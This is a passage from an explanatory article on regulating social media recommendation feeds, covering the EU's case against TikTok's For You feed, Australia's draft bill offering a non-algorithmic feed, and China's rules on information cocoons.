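TikTok may have better evidence. Martin mentions an internal review, reported by Bloomberg. It described a control group of about 10 per cent of users, who didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, comparing them with other users would show how much the changes reduced repetition.

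TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can examine and challenge the Commission's evidence. The Commission has not made a final decision, but if it confirms the breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its annual global revenue. These were the Commission's third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and the second, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

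The Commission's reasoning fits what is known about feedback loops, and its criticism of TikTok's evidence seems sound. Outsiders have less basis for judging how often the feed traps people, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The Commission still has to show that repetition harms people who might have sought out the same videos anyway.

Officials want TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. That would help avoid treating attention as endorsement, but most people give little explicit feedback. On Twitter, a feed based on users' stated preferences also showed them fewer tweets from political opponents. The KIDS Act, a proposed EU law, is more cautious and would let platforms use engagement to recommend content to children, but only alongside other signals.

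### An off switch in Australia

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government published a draft Digital Duty of Care Bill. Social media platforms would have to show users a pop-up message offering a feed without algorithmic recommendations, containing only posts from friends and accounts they follow. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that platforms could be fined up to A$109 million for failing to comply. The draft also contains wider duties to protect children from harm.

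The pop-up would address a weakness in the European rule, whose option analysts told Pearlman platforms had made hard to find. The recommended feed would still be the default, though most of the experts thought it better to make people opt in. Platforms have a financial reason to discourage opting out. El Malki and colleagues cite tests in which newest-first feeds cut time spent on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent.

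Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, support the duty of care but criticise the emphasis on a switch. They argue that there is no single algorithm to turn off, because platforms also use algorithms to detect spam, remove harmful posts and place advertisements. Even a newest-first feed follows rules about what to include and in what order. In their view, the important questions are what a recommender is designed to achieve and whose interests it serves. They would prefer feeds that prioritise a person's favourite accounts or chosen sources, or that let people see and change the aims of the ranking.

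The point about terminology is a weak objection to the bill, since a platform can stop recommending posts from strangers while still filtering spam. The criticism that users get only two choices, both designed by the platform, is more serious. Angus and colleagues also note that YouTube spreads out potentially harmful videos in teenagers' feeds. Switching off recommendations altogether would remove improvements like this along with the harm.

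Opting out of personalised ranking should reduce unwanted sequences of videos from strangers, which is the problem in the TikTok case. It does little about a one-sided choice of accounts, since people in the experiment on X kept following those accounts after turning the ranking off. It may also make it even harder to discover new material. For example, someone who follows thirty cookery accounts and opts out will see only what those accounts post.

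### China's rules on information cocoons

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. They require services to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Services must also let users choose or delete the tags used to describe them, so users can correct part of a profile without losing all of it. The rules forbid algorithms that lead people into addiction and encourage services to remove duplicates and spread out similar items.

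In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies began a roughly three-month campaign against several problems with algorithms, including "information cocoons". Sunstein had used this term in 2006, and in China it now means much the same as filter bubbles. The agencies told platforms to make recommendations more varied, stop pushing very similar content that encourages addiction, and provide working "not interested" buttons. Unlike the European option without profiling, a duty to vary recommendations also affects people who never open the settings.

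The 2022 rules also require services to promote "mainstream values" and to display suitable content in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches. A platform could therefore comply by showing each person a wider range of subjects but giving everyone the same approved view of politics. That would reduce repetition in individual feeds but would not increase exposure to the opposing arguments that Sunstein thought a democracy needed.
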